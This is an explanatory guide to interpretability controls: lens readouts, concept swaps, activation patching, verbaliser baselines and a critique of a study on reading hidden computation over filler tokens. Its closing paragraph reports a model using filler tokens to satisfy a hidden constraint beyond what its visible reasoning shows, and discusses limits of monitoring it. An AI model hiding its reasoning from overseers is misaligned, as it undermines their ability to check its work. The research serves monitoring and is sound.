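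After removing what copies of the inputs and the answer explain, Shalev Merin measured how much of the remaining variation each candidate explains. Let $s$ be that share:

$$D_+ = s(a+b) - s(a-b) \ \text{(addition)}, \qquad D_- = s(a-b) - s(a+b) \ \text{(subtraction)}$$

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

A fixed preference for sums raises $D_+$ and lowers $D_-$, so it cancels in $I$. The state passes if both differences are positive, $I$ is reliably above zero, and $I$ is at least $0.30N$, where $N$ is the average share explained by the value each problem requires.

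In Ouro-1.4B, $a+b$ explained 0.006 of the remaining variation on addition problems, and $a-b$ explained 0.004. On subtraction problems, they explained 0.001 and 0.008. These values give $D_+ = 0.002$, $D_- = 0.007$ and $I = 0.0045$. Since $N$ is 0.007, the ratio $I/N$ is about 0.64 and the state passes, although $a+b$ and $a-b$ each explain less than 1% of the remaining variation. The threshold comes from 420 artificial datasets that contained copies and arbitrary mixtures of the inputs but no computed sum. The highest ratio among them was 0.19.

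### The first swap test failed

Shalev Merin's original swap test compared the accuracy of probes instead of shares of variation, and it failed on a case with a known answer. Qwen2.5-7B was about to write a value it had computed, so the test should have detected that value, but the score was only 0.017, below the threshold. The state recorded the pair of digits in so much detail that probes could read four random functions of the pair 99% to 100% of the time, as well as $a+b$ and $a-b$. Accuracy was therefore near its maximum for every candidate and couldn't show which one the model needed.

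The version based on variation passed on two new cases, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral-7B. Shalev Merin chose Mistral to replace a smaller Qwen model after seeing that the smaller model had solved 78% of the problems, below the required 80%. The test gave no false positives on 420 new artificial datasets and one false positive on a later set of 270.

A more important limit for interpretation is that the test can detect values the model doesn't use. In small transformers that Shalev Merin trained for the purpose, it detected a value wherever a probe could read it beyond the copies, including at positions where nothing used it. Passing the test is evidence that a value is present, but showing that the model uses it requires a different experiment.

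### Readable at one token, used at another

To test for use, Shalev Merin replaced part of the model's state with the corresponding part from another prompt:

1. Average the states for each possible value, such as each country. The differences between these averages define the component to replace.
2. Remove any directions in that component that encode copies of the input words.
3. Insert the component from a prompt with a different value, and check whether the answer changes to match.
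4. Repeat with the whole state, which shows the largest effect to expect, and with a random component of the same size, which should do nothing.

Step 2 can change the conclusion. In one arithmetic test, inserting a component changed the value the model wrote in 30% of pairs when the component still included a copied digit, and in 2% of pairs after the copy was removed.

The most relevant result for bridge entities used the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" in Qwen2.5-7B, with three worked examples before it. The prompt doesn't name the country of city X. On 1,038 cities that the model knew, Shalev Merin replaced the country component after layers 8, 12 and 16:

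| Answers that changed to the other country's capital | Replaced at the city's name | Replaced at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Country component, copies removed | 79% | 0% |
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |

At the city's name, the country component had an effect 0.79 above the random control, while replacing only the copy of the name had no effect. At the last token, a simple readout identified the country with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole state there had no effect through layer 20. The information that decides the answer must therefore reach the last token after layer 20.

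Applying a lens to only the last token would have revealed the right country at a position where the answer didn't depend on it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related finding from earlier work, that models often retrieve the right bridge entity but don't use it in later layers. This can explain why a model can recall both facts but fails the combined question.

### Cases that stayed unresolved

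The answer to each sticker problem given to Ouro-1.4B is $a+b-c$, so the model never has to write $a+b$. The state just before the last digit of the answer passed the operation swap. But $a+b$ equals the answer plus $c$, so a model that found the answer another way could have a state that looks the same. Replacing the $a+b$ component changed the digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random component. Shalev Merin considers this effect too small to establish that the model uses $a+b$, but too large to rule it out.

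Another test concerned a claim by Kudo and colleagues that models compute intermediate values only while writing out their reasoning. The problems have an intermediate value $b = d_1 \pm d_2$ and an answer $k \pm b$. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, a probe at the last prompt token predicted $b$ with up to 0.58 accuracy, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common value. This result looks like evidence against the claim.

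To test whether the model carries $b$ towards the answer, Shalev Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer, such as $2+5$ and $4+3$, where $b$ is the second number. If the model carries $b$ on its own, moving it from the second problem to the first should give $2+3=5$, which answers neither problem. Shalev Merin replaced the whole state in every layer at all five positions between the equation for $b$ and the token before the answer. This gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, while replacing the states at the number's own token gave it in 88% to 90%.

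This supports Kudo and colleagues, because the model apparently doesn't carry $b$ by itself past its equation. However, we can't tell from pairs with equal answers whether the model carries a finished answer instead. In pairs with the same $k$ but different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, just below the 10% threshold. The model may therefore carry some weak early information about the answer, or about $b$ together with $k$. The test used only single-digit problems and one model, so the result may not extend to harder reasoning.

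### When the reading tool already knows the answer

A probe can work out a value from traces of the inputs. A *verbaliser*, a language model that receives another model's internal states and describes them in words, can do much more because it has also learned facts of its own. If the states contain enough information about the prompt, the verbaliser may answer the question itself.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with an *input-only baseline*, in which the verbaliser's underlying model received the original text and the question but no internal states. They compared this baseline with two verbalisation methods on six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes inserts the state of a single token into a model without training the model further. Latent Interpretation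 Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser and gives it the states of all tokens in a layer.

| Average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only, no internal states | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT did better than the baseline on some facts, including athletes' sports in Llama (0.84 against 0.76), but neither method had a higher average. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser's output reflects knowledge encoded in the other model.

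Li and colleagues then tested whether the states contain enough of the text to make this explanation plausible. They trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the states in layer 15, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model scored 0.82 on currencies, slightly above LIT, and 0.76 on athletes' sports, somewhat below LIT. Reconstructions from the state of one token were worse, but the Llama model still answered many questions correctly from them.

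In a stricter test, the researchers trained the target model on fictional biographies, so that it contained facts that the verbaliser lacked. When a person's attributes matched what one might guess from the name, LIT identified the country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. With entirely made-up people and attributes, both methods scored zero, although the target model had learned the facts.

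They also reversed the roles and gave the facts only to the verbaliser. A tool that described the target model would now score zero, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%. Guessing may explain some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes could try once per layer. Even so, both results suggest that the descriptions came largely from the verbaliser. The study mostly tested question answering, on models with about eight billion parameters, so other verbalisers might still be able to report a model's own knowledge.

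Even when the prompt omits the answer, a verbaliser that recovers "the animal that spins webs" can produce "spider" itself, even if the target model never inferred it. The logit lens and J-lens are less prone to this because they apply fixed calculations and can't look up facts, but they can still pick up associations already in the target model's state.

### An audit with only the answer

A similar baseline is useful for probes that detect hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up. Some of these probes are for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. The experimenter feeds a finished answer through the model and uses the model's internal states to predict whether the documents support the answer. A probe might succeed by comparing the answer with the documents, or because it has learned what invented answers tend to look like.

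Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, ran such probes with only the answer, with the question and answer, and with the documents as well. On long financial texts, the full version scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Let $A$ be the score of each version and $A_0$ the baseline for an uninformative probe. The share of the signal that the answer alone provides is

$$\frac{A_{\mathrm{answer\ only}} - A_0}{A_{\mathrm{full}} - A_0} = 80.6\%$$

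The documents and the question contributed the rest, so the probe didn't rely only on the answer. But the score of 0.97 by itself would have greatly overstated how much the probe checked the answer against the documents. On another set, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the false answers, the probe did nearly as well with the answer alone as with the full version. On TruthfulQA, which has short answers written by people and no documents, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question helped a little.

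Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with meaningless strings. These controls indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not a simple procedural error. *PARALLAX* (2026) identifies a related leak in a detector that compares the states just before and after the answer token. The earlier state already encodes the answer's text.

### Swapping one concept for another

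To show that a model uses a concept, an experimenter can change it and see whether the answer changes to match. The Anthropic team behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this with the J-lens. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the internal state, its J-lens vector. Let $v_s$ be the vector for "spider", $v_t$ the one for "ant", and $V = [v_s\ v_t]$. The swap is

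$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amount of each vector in the state $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If the state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap removes 2.8 units of "spider" and adds 2.8 of "ant". The rest of the state stays the same.

On "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this replacement changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, replacing the concept with a random one from the same category changed the answer to the one that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely damaging the model's state would be unlikely to produce these particular answers.

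The vector for "ant" might have partly encoded the answer, "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer at different depths. The middle-step swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests it acted before the model had found the answer.

They also tested whether the J-lens had found the part of the state that affects the answer. For each of 90 prompts, they estimated the bridge concept without the lens by averaging the states from prompts that pointed to the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracting the average over all concepts. They split this estimate into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted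 in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they held the J-lens part fixed while swapping the remainder, the figure dropped to 6%. A probe that reads the full state may therefore succeed mainly because of components that have little effect on the answer.

### The same word can matter in one task and not in another

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages whose language was clear but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or check for a change of language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answer Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Even after the swap, the model continued the passage in fluent Spanish and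 could detect a French sentence.

The readout looked similar in all four tasks, so it couldn't have revealed this difference. The model clearly uses information about Spanish to write Spanish, but the component that the J-lens labels "Spanish" isn't necessary for that task. A claim that a model uses a concept should therefore specify the task as well as the layer and position.

Another test used the length of a line of text. When the model only had to continue the text and break the line in the right place, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers had no effect. When asked for the line's length, the model answered "46", and a swap changed this to "65". When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S". This last result is good evidence of an intermediate step, because the number is in neither the prompt nor the output.

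### Reservations about the swaps

In a review published alongside Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, Neel Nanda finds the two-step results convincing but discusses another explanation. A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne could activate a general notion of Frenchness. Combined with the request for a capital, this might produce "Paris" without a separate step in which the model identifies France. Swapping France for China would still work, because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness.

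Nanda thinks the comparison at different depths makes it unlikely that "France" and "Paris" were both expressions of the same general notion in Claude. If they were, swapping either should be about equally effective, but swapping the middle step worked better in the layers where the model was presumably still computing the answer. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the middle step had a weak effect, and swapping the answer consistently worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

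Shalev Merin's experiment with cities and capitals is open to the same objection. The component that distinguishes French cities from Japanese ones could encode a general association with France, which the model could combine with "capital". Questions with less closely related steps would be a better test. In the question about Tesla, an experimenter could replace 86, his age at death, with 79. If the answer changed from radon to gold, it would be hard to imagine a general association that linked the number to the element.

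Nanda also warns that errors in the lens matter more when researchers change a state than when they only read it. The vector for "spider" is an approximation, so a swap may leave part of the concept in place and add unrelated material. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the two-step swaps on three open models, and they succeeded 52%, 29% and 6% of the time. The lowest rate may reflect how well the method suits the model as much as how the model reasons. The paper also found that a swap in a looped model works only if it covers every remaining pass through the layers.

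### What a successful swap adds to a readout

A successful swap shows, as a readout does not, that the model's answer depends on the swapped part of the state and that changing the concept changes the answer in the expected way. The formula also partly guards against forcing in a new concept that the model had no place for, because there is almost nothing to exchange if the original state contains almost none of either word. Consistent with this, the Anthropic swaps failed most often when the original concept was weak in the readout.

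| Concept in the readout? | Answer changes as predicted? | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the concept there, or something closely tied to it |
| Yes | No | The concept is unused there, or the swap missed the part that matters |
| No | Yes | The readout missed the concept, or the swap inserted the answer |
| No | No | The concept is absent, or both methods missed it |

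When replacing the concept fails to change the answer, researchers need to compare that result with an intervention that should work, such as replacing the whole state. If replacing the whole state does change the answer, the model probably uses something other than the concept at that position. If neither replacement changes the answer, as at the last token of the city prompts, that position doesn't affect the answer at the layers tested.

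A successful swap can't show whether the model inferred a concept or copied it from the prompt, because the model can use either. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the representations of countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that contain the original concept, such as "the capital of France is". The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. These trials show that a model can use one representation to answer several kinds of questions, but not that it inferred the concept. The spider result supports inference because "spider" was not in the prompt.

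## Combining the controls in one experiment and judging a published result

No single control shows both that a model inferred a concept and that the concept affected its answer, so experimenters have to combine controls. They should make the main choices before seeing any results.

### A working order

1. Choose the targets and their foils. Write down which layer, position and score will decide the result.
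2. Run the absence check on every complete prompt, including the shuffled versions and those with planted distractors.
3. Pilot the whole procedure on one task where the model has to copy and one where it can't.
4. Run every condition on the same items.
5. Make each comparison within an item, then average over items.
6. Report how many items each step removed, and why.

The first step matters because a lens gives a score for every layer and position. With 30 layers and 10 positions, about 15 of the 300 scores would pass a 5% significance test even if there were no real effect. Even six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive, according to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). An experimenter who doesn't know which layer to use can choose one using half of the items and report the result for the other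 half.

In the copying pilot, the model could repeat a nonsense word from a list. The absence check should reject every one of these prompts, and the word's score should drop sharply when the experimenter removes it. The other pilot can use bare questions such as "The capital of Peru is", which contain no answer to copy. A procedure that doesn't distinguish these two tasks won't work on harder cases. A known case of this kind exposed the fault in Shalev Merin's first swap test.

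*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another pilot, which runs the same analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper reports a similar test on a randomly initialised BERT, an older Google language model, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Parts of the network's state correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes such weak correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is far above chance and still no better than the random network's. The random network is therefore often the fairer baseline.

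### Analysing by item

For a target $a$ with the prompt $p$, the prompt-specific gain is the paired difference from the section on choosing foils. The foil $f$ no longer has to be the answer to the other prompt, $q$:

$$g = [S_a(p) - S_a(q)] - [S_f(p) - S_f(q)]$$

The result is the average of $g$ over $n$ items, with a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gains. Using the same items in every condition makes the comparison more precise, because differences between easy and hard items largely cancel. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it applies equally to two conditions:

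$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

If both conditions vary equally and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance.

Five rewordings each of 100 questions still count as 100 items, because rewordings of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage tripled after accounting for the shared passages. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual rewordings. If "spider" and "sheep" serve as each other's comparison, their gains come from the same two prompts, so the pair should count as one unit.

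Exclusions can change a result as much as the analysis does. A report might state that of 200 candidate items, 30 failed the absence check, the model couldn't answer 25, and 5 had no suitable foil, which left 140. If the experimenter keeps only correctly answered prompts, it helps to report the lens results for the others separately, to show whether the target also appears when the model answers incorrectly.

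### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are mean log probabilities at one layer, for 100 items:

| | On the target's own prompt | On another item's prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −3.0 | −7.5 | 4.5 |
| Foil | −6.8 | −7.4 | 0.6 |

The foil's rise of 0.6 measures how much the prompt favours any word of this kind. Subtracting it leaves a prompt-specific gain of $4.5 - 0.6 = 3.9$ nats (units of natural logarithm), so the ratio of the target's probability to the foil's is about 50 times higher on the target's own prompt. If the gains have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 4.5.

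Suppose 10% of the prompts contained their own target. A planted distractor gains 2.5 nats in the same layer. If leaked targets gain as much as distractors, leakage explains about $0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.25$ of the 3.9 nats.

That assumption is shaky, because Niu and colleagues found that the logits of planted words in Llama-3.1-8B rose by anywhere from 0.58 to 6.55 on average, depending on the question and the context. If log probabilities rose by the same amounts, leaks in 10% of prompts would explain between 0.06 and 0.66 nats. Leakage also has a limit that doesn't depend on distractors, because a log probability can't exceed zero. A target that starts at −7.5 can gain at most 7.5, so leaks in 10% of typical prompts can add at most 0.75 to the average. The conclusion holds in each case. An experimenter who has the prompts should drop the leaked ones and recalculate, but a reader of a published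 study often has only an estimate like this.

The same gain of 3.9 could also come almost entirely from echo:

| | Mostly retrieval | Mostly echo |
|---|---|---|
| Own prompts that contain the target | 10% | 90% |
| Gain of a planted distractor | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Gain on all prompts | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Gain on prompts without the target | 3.65 | 0.3 |

The second pattern could arise if nearly every prompt included a passage that named the answer. Re-pairing prompts and targets wouldn't reveal this, because the other item's prompt has a different passage, so the target's score falls whether the model understood the question or copied the word. Planting the target in a prompt with a different answer would reveal it, because the target's score would rise by about 4 nats there too.

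The runs with planted distractors can also show whether a distractor lowers the target's score. Liu and Chu measure this effect separately from the rise in the distractor's own score.

### What each control can and cannot do

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld answer | Direct copying of the target | Copying its meaning from a synonym or translation, elimination, loose association | The check misses a token, a demonstration or the system text |
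| Reworded query | Success through words shared with the answer or the supporting passage | Matching by synonyms, and copying once the model has found the passage | The new wording is harder |
| Planted distractor | A large general echo, if the distractor barely rises | How strongly the model echoes the target itself | The distractor differs from the target in category or frequency |
| Shuffled words | Success from the vocabulary alone, if the score falls | Whether the model needed the word order or the strange text disrupted it | Readers take any fall as proof of understanding |
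| Shuffled demonstration labels | Success from the format and the label words alone, if the score falls | Whether the model lost the rule or copied different labels | With two labels, about half stay correct |
| Re-paired prompts and targets | Lens bias, word frequency and a category that all the prompts share | Leaks in the target's own prompt, close associations | Some targets keep their own prompt |
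| Reordered context | An effect of one particular position | Echo, since every order contains the same words | Too few orders |
| Causal test | A readout that has no effect on the answer | Whether the model inferred the concept or copied it | The inserted state also carries the answer or a copied input |

### A study of hidden reasoning over dots

The table can also guide a reader through a published study. Research on filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, provides a good test case. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots in place of written reasoning, but only with special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 large models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points without that training.

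Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tried to read what models compute over such tokens. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks. The filler was dots, the alphabet or counting ("1 2 3"), and each prompt had five demonstrations. These are the results for DeepSeek V3:

| Task | Hidden value | Accuracy without and with filler | Hidden value in the top two | Named by a Claude judge |
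|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54% and 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21% and 24% | 35% | 82% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61% and 70% | 67% | 93% |
| ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 81 | 31% and 61% | 82% | 83% |

To find the hidden values, the researchers applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers. For each token $w$ in example $e$, they subtracted its average probability over all examples and added up what remained:

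$$R_e(w) = \sum_{\ell,\,t}\left[P_e(w \mid \ell, t) - \bar P(w \mid \ell, t)\right]$$

Subtracting the average works like a re-pairing baseline, since it removes tokens that rank high on every prompt. The fourth column shows how often the hidden value was among the top two numbers or words after this subtraction. For the last column, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the top 50 tokens without the question and tried to guess the value. It succeeded if the value was among its first two guesses. When there were two facts, both numbers had to be right. These scores cover only questions that the model answered correctly.

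The study includes several of the controls, in some form:

| Control | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Withheld answer | Leaves out capitals that share most of their country's or state's name, but has no check for numbers |
| Reworded query | None |
| Planted distractor | Unneeded variables in the equations |
| Shuffled words | Scrambled filler, with the question intact |
| Re-paired targets | Token lists swapped between examples |
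| Causal test | Internal states at the filler positions moved between examples |

Good evidence supports the claim that filler helps. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, and scrambled filler raised accuracy by about ten points less than ordered filler on the Mozart task. The gain for DeepSeek V3 on two facts is small, although 9% of its answers changed from wrong to right with counting filler.

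The swapped lists show that the readout contains information about the particular question. When Sonnet received another example's list, its score with ten dots fell from 93% to 1% on one fact and from 82% to zero on two, so the judge wasn't guessing from the type of task. But this control doesn't rule out copying, because a number copied from the question would also be missing from another question's list.

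### Did the model copy the numbers?

The equation task gives the best evidence against copying, although the conference abstract of *Reading Between the Dots* mentions only the other three tasks. Each equation prompt states a starting number, such as 51, and the model has to compute the next value, in this case 81. The computed value was among the top five numbers in the readout in 95% of examples, while the stated number was among them in only 22%. A readout that mainly copied the prompt should have favoured the stated number.

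The unneeded variables act as distractors. In 45% of the examples, another number outranked the computed value. That number usually came from a later step of the same calculation, and it was another quantity from the problem only 7% of the time. Unneeded numbers therefore ranked first in at most about 3% of all examples. The hidden value could also match a number in the prompt by chance. If a prompt contained eight random numbers from 0 to 99, this would happen about 8% of the time, far too rarely to explain a recovery rate of 82%.

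Numbers from the question were more prominent in the Mozart task. When the readout missed the age, its top number was the one to be added, such as 93, in 39% to 69% of cases. The calculation requires that number, so it may appear as part of the calculation. An unrelated number, such as a room number at the start of the prompt, would give a cleaner measure of echo.

An absence check would also have flagged some of the filler. Counting to 50 puts half of the atomic numbers up to 100 into the prompt. The system text also states the length of the filler, so the prompt contains "10", "25" or "50", the atomic numbers of neon, manganese and tin. In the Mozart task, the hidden value was in the top two for 91% to 93% of examples with 25 or 50 counted numbers, and for 81% to 85% with the same number of dots. Echo may not explain this difference, because the counted numbers are the same in every prompt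 and subtracting the average should remove much of their effect. Comparing hidden values inside and outside the counted range would test this. The results with dots are high enough to support the main claim without the counting data.

### What the judge adds

The judge's scores need more caution. A question about tungsten and carbon contains both names, and if the names appear in the token list, Claude can supply the atomic numbers 74 and 6 from its own knowledge. In one list in the paper, the top token is the Chinese word for boron and the second is "Neptune", while the numbers 93 and 5 come lower. If the question was about neptunium and boron, the model may have copied the meaning of "boron" and expressed it in Chinese.

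To test what the judge relied on, Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers from the lists for DeepSeek V3. Sonnet's score fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as without a judge. When they kept the names but replaced the two hidden numbers with random ones, the score fell to 39%. They conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list.

The second test also shows that Sonnet often named both numbers after the researchers had removed them, presumably by working them out from the names. The true share may be higher than 39%, because the random replacements could have misled the judge. Deleting the numbers would have avoided this. The 82% partly reflects Claude's knowledge of chemistry, so for DeepSeek V3 the 35% without a judge is the safer estimate of how often the readout shows both numbers. The letter task has the same weakness, since a judge that sees "Haryana"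 can supply "Chandigarh", and the study doesn't repeat the removal test there.

Two changes to the prompt would help. The experimenter could mention gold without asking about it and count how often the judge reports 79. Or the experimenter could describe tungsten in the question as the metal in light-bulb filaments, so that the name "tungsten" in the list could no longer be copied from the prompt.

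Even when the lens finds both atomic numbers without a judge, that isn't evidence that the model added them. With ten dots, both numbers were in DeepSeek V3's top two for 34% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. Their sum was in the top two for 22% of correct answers but 2% of wrong ones. The model often seems to have retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

### What the transplants show

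Finding a value at the filler dots doesn't prove that the model uses it there. In small transformers that Shalev Merin trained, a probe could read a computed value at filler tokens with 63% to 100% accuracy, but the models used the value only at an earlier token.

Brauer and colleagues therefore moved the key-value cache, the stored information that later tokens read through attention, from one example's filler positions to another's. In 500 pairs of one-fact questions with the same number to add, using 100 dots as filler, the answer to the question the cache came from rose from rank 96 to rank 11, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the equations, the corresponding answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave it in 6% of pairs.

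They also tested individual positions in the two-fact task. The first atomic number was readable with the lens at 12 of 53 positions, and moving only those 12 produced 93% of the full effect on the other answer's rank. Moving the remaining 41 had much less effect. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the filler positions, especially those 12.

The transplants don't show which information matters, because they move everything stored at those positions, which could include the name "Mozart", the starting number of an equation or a finished sum. Shalev Merin's test with equal answers would be stricter. With $35 + 40$ and $45 + 30$, for example, moving only the 45 into the first question would change its answer to 85, while moving a finished sum would leave it at 75. The experimenter would also have to remove copies of names and other inputs from the state, as in the test with cities.

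The choice of lens doesn't seem to matter much. The J-lens and the logit lens read both atomic numbers and their sum best at the same layers and positions, with accuracies within about two points of each other. Both lenses read the first atomic number best at the label "Filler:", which comes before the first dot. The model may therefore need the dots less for retrieving the first fact than for the steps that follow.

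### Uncertainty and scope

The error bars on the main decoding results show the range across filler conditions, so they don't show how much the results would change with other questions. The 3,239 one-fact results come from nine filler conditions that share many of the same questions, and the two-fact questions reuse the same 90 elements in different combinations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends statistical models with crossed random effects for data like these. Here, such a model would separately estimate how much the results vary with the first element, the second element and the filler condition. The large differences would probably remain, but small ones between language models or filler types might not.

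Brauer and colleagues limit their claims about monitoring to tasks with a clear hidden value and a model that isn't trying to conceal it. Baherwani and colleagues describe a harder case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 used filler tokens to satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without losing accuracy on its main task. Reading such a constraint from the filler tokens would require a model that can do this and whose internal states researchers can access.
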